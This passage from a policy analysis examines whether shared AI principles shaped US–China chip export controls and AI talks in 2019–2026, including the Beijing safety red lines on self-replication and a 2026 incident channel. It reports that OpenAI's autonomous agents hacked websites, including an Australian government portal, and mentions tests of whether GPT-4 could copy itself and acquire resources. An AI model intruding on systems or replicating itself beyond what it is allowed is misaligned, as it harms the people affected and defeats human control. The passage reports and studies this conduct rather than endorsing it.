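American policy on chips loosened in 2025 and early 2026, so restraint is most plausible in this period. In April 2025, the Trump administration halted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the export limits. It allowed them again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*), while the two governments were bargaining over tariffs and rare earths. After meeting Xi, Trump announced in December that Nvidia could also sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

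The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau would now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal, if the exporter met certain conditions. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what American customers had received. American orders had to come first, an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and buyers had to screen out unauthorised users. The bureau justified the change by the need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority". In a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) statement, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Both reasons concern technological competition, and the policy loosened because officials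 had changed their minds about how to win it.

It is unclear how many chips reached China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee found that by 11 May the bureau had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) gives 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. All three belong to the alliance that endorsed the Beijing AI Principles, and the Pentagon links them to the Chinese military. The conditions in the January rule concern supply, security and military use, so supporting AI principles did not help a company get approval.

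In July, after the United States had approved H200 sales to China, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports sales to Chinese customers of $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October for the whole family of chips that includes the H200. It also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, because China had restricted imports to encourage its companies to use domestic processors. China's restrictions partly replaced the controls that the United States had relaxed. By November Nvidia had stopped the shipments without publicly explaining why.

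On 16 November the bureau closed a remaining gap that had let Chinese companies rent time in data centres elsewhere on the best American chips, which they could not buy. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of computing power. That limit equals roughly 570 chips of 21,000 units each, the ceiling for chips covered by the January rule. The bureau also formally rescinded a Biden-era rule that had set worldwide limits on chip exports.

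The only delay that officials openly linked to relations with China came shortly before this rule. The Commerce Department had been slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, quotes Trump's answer when he was asked about tougher measures on the day he left for Asia. He said that nobody would want to "insult China just before you get there". He was protecting a summit and a trade truce. The delay was also brief, since the bureau released the new rule that same day. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

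The two leaders were friendly in Shenzhen on 19 November but left their disputes over chips unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In a speech there, Trump called the United States the "world leader in superintelligence", conceded that the technology had "some bad elements", and rejected "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so his claim doesn't contradict the letter of item 23, which concerns much more capable systems, but its spirit is the opposite of building superintelligence for all humanity rather than one state. In July Xi had said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", which is much closer to item 23, though China had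 an obvious interest in saying so because the chip controls were holding it back.

### Principles as instruments of rivalry

American officials referred to the OECD principles mostly when talking to allies. Canada and France had proposed an international body of experts on AI, which became the Global Partnership on AI. The United States feared that the body would lead to heavy regulation, and was the last G7 country to agree to join. When it did so in May 2020, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said that democracies needed shared principles to counter China, which he accused of twisting technology to threaten civil liberties.

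The Global Partnership on AI began work on 15 June 2020 with 14 countries and the European Union. Its members committed to the values in the OECD Recommendation, and the OECD hosted its secretariat. China and India had both accepted nearly the same values only through the G20, a year before, but India was a founding member and China did not belong. Formal acceptance of the principles therefore didn't determine membership. India's standing as a democracy and a partner of the other founders probably mattered more.

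The connection is plainer in the joint statement that the United States and the European Union issued in Pittsburgh in September 2021. In the section on AI, the two sides promised to uphold the OECD Recommendation and expressed concern about authoritarian governments that used AI for social control. Another section dealt with coordinating export controls. Neither section named China, but the reference was clear.

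China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI included a role in writing international rules, and by 2019 the science ministry was presenting the national principles as an achievement under that plan. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 condemned exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress, a description that, in China's view, fit the partnership and the chip controls. In 2026 Xi proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, according to The Daily Jagran. Exclusion from the Western groups may have given China another motive to build its own, but its wish to shape the rules was older than those groups.

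None of this shows that the texts made the rivalry worse. The United States would have sought allies against China even without the OECD principles, and the G20 text gave the two governments something in common, though they did little with it.

### Whether soft law can change how rivals behave

Supporters of shared principles can point out that seven years is a short time. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Soviet Union and 34 other states promised among other things to respect human rights, was not legally binding either. Within a year dissidents in Moscow had formed a group to report breaches, which Western governments raised at review meetings for more than a decade. Some historians believe that this helped to weaken communist rule. The AI principles could similarly give officials a shared vocabulary, which reformers on both sides could use once the danger became more obvious.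 In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). All the 2019 texts include human control in some form.

The Helsinki Final Act had regular review meetings and citizens who risked prison to hold their governments to it, whereas the G20 text has no follow-up, and no Chinese or American group has campaigned on it. If the principles were working slowly, one would expect a few early signs by now, such as an official arguing against a chip rule because it would feed a race both governments had promised to avoid. The official reasons for the controls are security and market share. The principles may still have a slow effect, but the agreement on military decisions came in the same week as new chip restrictions, so a shared worry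 about control has not yet reduced the competition.

Sceptics reply that the principles are too vague to bind any state. The United States complied with the G20 text when it banned the H200, when it allowed the chip, and when it restricted remote access to such chips. Because the text was compatible with every option, it can't explain why the government chose one of them.

A simple model shows why vagueness matters between rivals. Suppose two governments can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gains 3 points. If both race, each gains only 2, because racing is expensive and dangerous. A government that races alone gains 4 and leaves its rival with 1. Each government therefore gains one point more by racing, whatever the other does. A public promise changes this only if breaking it loses a government more than one point. The expected loss is roughly the chance that others will recognise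 the breach, multiplied by the damage to the government's reputation. If the damage is 5 points and the chance is 10%, the expected loss is 0.5 and both still race. If a clear text and regular inspections raised the chance to 30%, the expected loss would be 1.5 and both would hold back.

This also explains why the OECD's privacy guidelines could shape so many laws even though they carried no penalties. A country benefits from protecting its citizens' data even if its neighbours don't protect theirs, so it needs no assurance about what they will do. By contrast, holding back in a race benefits a country only if its rival does the same.

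Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, though. "Foreign policy interests" is a vaguer phrase than "human rights", but the bureau could use it to cut off 28 organisations because a statute gave it the power to act. The AI principles lack both clear wording and an institution with that power. Even a precise clause on racing might not have helped, since probably neither government would have accepted it in 2019.

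The remaining view is that governments use principles mainly to build coalitions. If so, officials would mention principles to allies and leave them out when acting against a rival. The American record from 2019 to 2021 fits this view well, since Kratsios and the Pittsburgh statement appealed to shared values and the bureau's rules did not. The Chinese record also fits, because China addressed its most cooperative texts to foreign governments, many of them in developing countries.

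Shared principles on trustworthy AI were not very effective at settling what American allies would sell to China. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, both accepted the OECD Recommendation in 2019. In November 2026, according to ETV Bharat, American senators were still considering a bill to compel the two countries to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

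## Whether the principles led to talks between the United States and China

Even principles that restrained no policy could have helped start talks between the United States and China. A drafter who met foreign colleagues while comparing lists of principles might have met them again at a summit, and officials who needed agreed language might have borrowed a phrase that both sides had already accepted. American and Chinese scientists, diplomats and presidents discussed the dangers of AI much more often between 2023 and 2026 than before, so there are many meetings to examine.

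The table covers whether the participants' published documents cite any of the principles, whether people who wrote or organised the principles took part, and whether a simpler cause would have led to the meeting anyway.

| Meeting or text | Principles cited | Drafters or organisers who took part | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, from October 2023 | None known | Several, from Asilomar, Montréal and Beijing | Alarm at ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
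| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | None | A few as guests; governments agreed the text | The same alarm, and a British bid to lead |
| Two UN General Assembly resolutions, March and July 2024 | None of the 2017 to 2019 texts, it appears | None known | Competition for support in developing countries |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | No joint text published | None known | A Biden–Xi summit six months earlier |
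| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear decisions, November 2024 | None | None known | Long-standing fear of accidental nuclear war |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | None known | None known | Trade talks, a state visit and runaway AI agents |

### The case for cross-cultural cooperation

Some of the drafters had a theory of how such talks could help. In 2020, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu published *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-Cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*. Ó hÉigeartaigh had been at Asilomar, and he and Zeng had both spoken at the Future of Life Institute's 2019 conference. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the five argued that misunderstanding and mistrust between cultures often obstruct cooperation more than disagreement over ethical principles does. They thought countries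 would have to work out together where global standards were needed, rather than all follow the same standards on everything.

As remedies, *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (2020) recommends publishing documents in several languages and setting up research exchanges, and it mentions distance and immigration rules as further obstacles. It also quotes Jeffrey Ding, who studied China at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI and thought talk of an AI arms race was "overblown". If he was right, better information alone would reduce some of the rivalry.

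The Chinese version of the Asilomar list that turned a warning about corner-cutting into one about loopholes is a good example of what the five co-authors had in mind. But their theory doesn't explain the chip controls well, because the American officials who restricted chip exports in 2022 quoted China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and had understood it correctly. Two governments that each want to lead can trust their translations and still disagree. Exchanges between researchers are therefore likely to help most with problems on which both sides already want the same thing, such as keeping AI under human control.

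### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are private meetings at which Chinese and Western researchers agree on public statements. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Tsinghua University's Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house. Zeng and Max Tegmark were among the others who signed its statement. The signatories included two of Asilomar's organisers, a co-author of the Montréal Declaration and the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles.

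Besides sending people, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) invited Western safety researchers to address its annual conference in June 2023, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke by video. It hosted the second dialogue in Beijing in March 2024. Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun and Zeng, who had all served on the committee behind the national Governance Principles, signed the statement from that meeting.

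This is the best evidence that the principles brought people together, though it is much stronger for Zeng than for Bengio. Bengio's 2018 declaration had no clause on superintelligence, and by his own account he became seriously worried about losing control of AI only in 2023, after ChatGPT. He would probably have joined a dialogue of this kind even if he had never written any principles. Zeng had put superintelligence and AI races into a Chinese text that BAAI published four years earlier, and he already knew several of the Western participants.

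The Ditchley signatories wrote that governments, above all those of the leading AI nations, had a responsibility to "rein in reckless competition". "Reckless" includes hasty but well-meaning teams, which Beijing's phrase "malicious AI race" did not cover. The signatories also mentioned both careless and malicious actors, so their wording is closer than Beijing's to the worry behind Asilomar's item 5. It would still count as altered under the grading rule used for the earlier texts, because item 5 asks developers to cooperate with one another and the Ditchley statement asks governments to step in. Addressing governments was an improvement, because laboratories had shown little sign of cooperating in the previous six years.

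The Beijing statement of March 2024 sets out "red lines" that no AI system should cross. One of them is close to item 22, Recursive Self-Improvement, which both Chinese texts of 2019 had dropped. Under it, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Item 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to do such things. The red line is broader because it also covers systems that acquire the ability by accident, but a laboratory could comply with it by approving a self-improving system and taking few precautions. Graded strictly, item 22 is again "altered", though the two demands share an aim and much of their content.

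In 2018 Zeng had noticed the word "self-improvement" in the Asilomar list, so he could have brought the idea to the meeting. A more recent source was a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, in which an outside group checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. By 2024 people working on AI safety would have thought of a red line on replication without looking at the 2017 list.

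The dialogues later focused more on institutions, which the 2019 texts mostly lacked. In Venice in September 2024, participants proposed agreements through which countries' safety authorities would prepare for AI emergencies together. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that outsiders could verify, but neither proposal is binding.

### Bletchley and the two General Assembly resolutions

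On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a declaration on the safety of the most capable AI models. It acknowledges that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that people might lose control of systems whose goals don't match their own. The G20 text of 2019 mentioned neither risk, so the two governments had moved closer to Asilomar's items 10 and 21. The declaration doesn't mention races between developers or between countries.

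The Bletchley Declaration does not cite the OECD or the G20 either. Its call for "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" AI resembles their wording, but by then the European Commission, large companies and many national strategies used the same words. The British government invited China to a meeting on catastrophic risk because new models had alarmed ministers and it wanted Britain to lead on the subject.

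The people who drafted the principles mattered more in what followed. Britain's guest list for the summit included the Future of Life Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation founded by Brian Tse, who had spoken on cooperation with China at the institute's 2019 conference. The summit commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Bengio. Governments nominated experts to a panel advising him, and China's member was Zeng. Bengio, who had helped write the Montréal Declaration, and Zeng, who had led the drafting of the Beijing principles, were thus working on a document for some 30 governments, although each could have been chosen for his research alone.

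Diplomats produced the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. The United States led the resolution of 21 March on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and China led the one of 1 July on helping poorer countries build their own AI. The Assembly adopted both by consensus, and each country backed the other's text. Neither text covers military uses, so neither addresses the subject of Asilomar's item 18.

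The American resolution refers to the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted in 2021. China had accepted that text, but the United States, which was outside UNESCO at the time, had not. The recommendation therefore provided common ground that China had already approved, much as the G20 text might have, and it included nearly every country. The resolution also calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. China accepted this in 2024, in a text that nobody would enforce, as it had accepted "human rights and democratic values" in the G20 annex of 2019.

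China's resolution calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which in Chinese diplomatic language is a complaint about export controls. Both governments were competing for the goodwill of developing countries, and that is enough to explain two resolutions within four months.

### Geneva and Lima

At a summit in California in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the first official talks between their governments devoted to AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and China's foreign ministry sent the head of its department for North America. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. Neither side is known to have mentioned the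 G20 principles, although both could have put them on the agenda without argument.

At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Clause 9.3 of the Montréal Declaration is an obvious precedent, since it reserves every decision to kill for a human being, but American and Soviet planners had feared decades earlier that machines might launch missiles by mistake. Scholars from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had also been discussing AI and national security in unofficial talks since 2019.

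One phrase in the American account of the Lima meeting can be traced to a Chinese text. The two presidents agreed to develop military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner", which is nearly the wording of China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. That initiative came after the national Governance Principles of 2019, which avoided military matters altogether.

### The dialogue of September 2026

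The next attempt came out of trade negotiations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations. The agenda also included tariff reductions, a trade council and an investment council. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as the chairmen. The ministry's description of the dialogue as the first leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva, unless it was counting only meetings within the trade talks, and suggests that officials weren't building on that effort.

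Xi was in Washington on a state visit that week. According to the Chinese account of his talks with Donald Trump, he offered to continue the dialogue and to work jointly to prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The two governments then agreed on a regular AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name is not evidence that the talks drew on the Asilomar or Beijing principles.

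The need to show that an AI intrusion was not a deliberate attack would explain the channel even if officials had never read a set of AI principles. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI had acknowledged its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The article also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how Beijing or Washington could assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. The fund manager Stephen Wu told Agence France-Presse that the most important details would be what counts as an "incident" and who sits at each end of the channel.

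A hotline also does not stop a race. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and kept adding nuclear weapons for years. Under item 5, competitors should prevent accidents by maintaining their standards, while an incident channel limits the damage after an accident happens.

Bessent's plans for November came closer to item 5. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted a direct alert channel for serious incidents and expected the countries to go on competing. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) likewise proposed that the next round discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Comparing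 tests would give American and Chinese officials a better idea of whether the other country's laboratories were cutting corners, something none of the earlier official meetings had offered.

### Whether the November exchange took place

It is not clear whether the next dialogue, planned for 27 November, took place. United Daily News reported that both sides had formally confirmed the date and that their teams had met several times to settle the agenda and participants. But The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear in December. It added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

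Neither government is known to have announced a session on the 27th. Officials may have met quietly, but China's commerce ministry had publicised the September session promptly, so the lack of an announcement makes a postponement somewhat more likely. The American rule of 16 November on remote access to chips, which two Chinese ministries opposed, would be a plausible reason.

The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but the evidence that they agreed humans should stay involved in military decisions is mainly Bessent's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Bessent said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether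 a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. If only the operation needed approval, a general could approve an offensive and leave a swarm of drones to choose its targets, which would breach Montréal's clause 9.3.

The Chinese account is vaguer about weapons. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The same phrase, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, appears in the 2021 Ethical Norms of the national expert committee, whose members included Zeng, Huang and Xue, and again in the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. This is the clearest case of later talks using wording from the principles, although the 2019 text itself asked only for "controllable" systems, and any leader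 who prizes order might have said something similar.

### Whether the talks reach people with power

Sceptics of the scientists' dialogues reply that the people who attend them decide very little. Scientists agreed on red lines in Beijing in March 2024, but when diplomats met in Geneva two months later, they argued about chips. The official talks of 2026 also support the sceptics. The chairmen were responsible for trade and finance, and no drafter of any of the principles is known to have been in either delegation.

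Officials did sometimes hear from the drafters, however. Zeng and Jack Clark were the invited speakers at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, which American and Chinese diplomats attended. Clark had belonged to the OECD's expert group and by then worked at the AI company Anthropic. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns about self-replicating systems, came out six months after the Beijing red lines. The timing is consistent with the dialogue having influenced the framework, though the officials who wrote it could have read the same research.

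Advisers with influence in government may also disagree with the safety researchers. Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, lectured the Politburo on AI in October 2018. At a forum in Hong Kong in late 2026, which Xue helped moderate, Gao rejected calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, saying that "development is paramount". The Free Press Journal reports that Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, but also urged mandatory incident reporting and a definition of AI accidents shared by both countries.

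Gao accepted restrictions on systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. These restrictions are narrower than item 22 because they would not cover a system designed to build ever more capable successors with the same goals.
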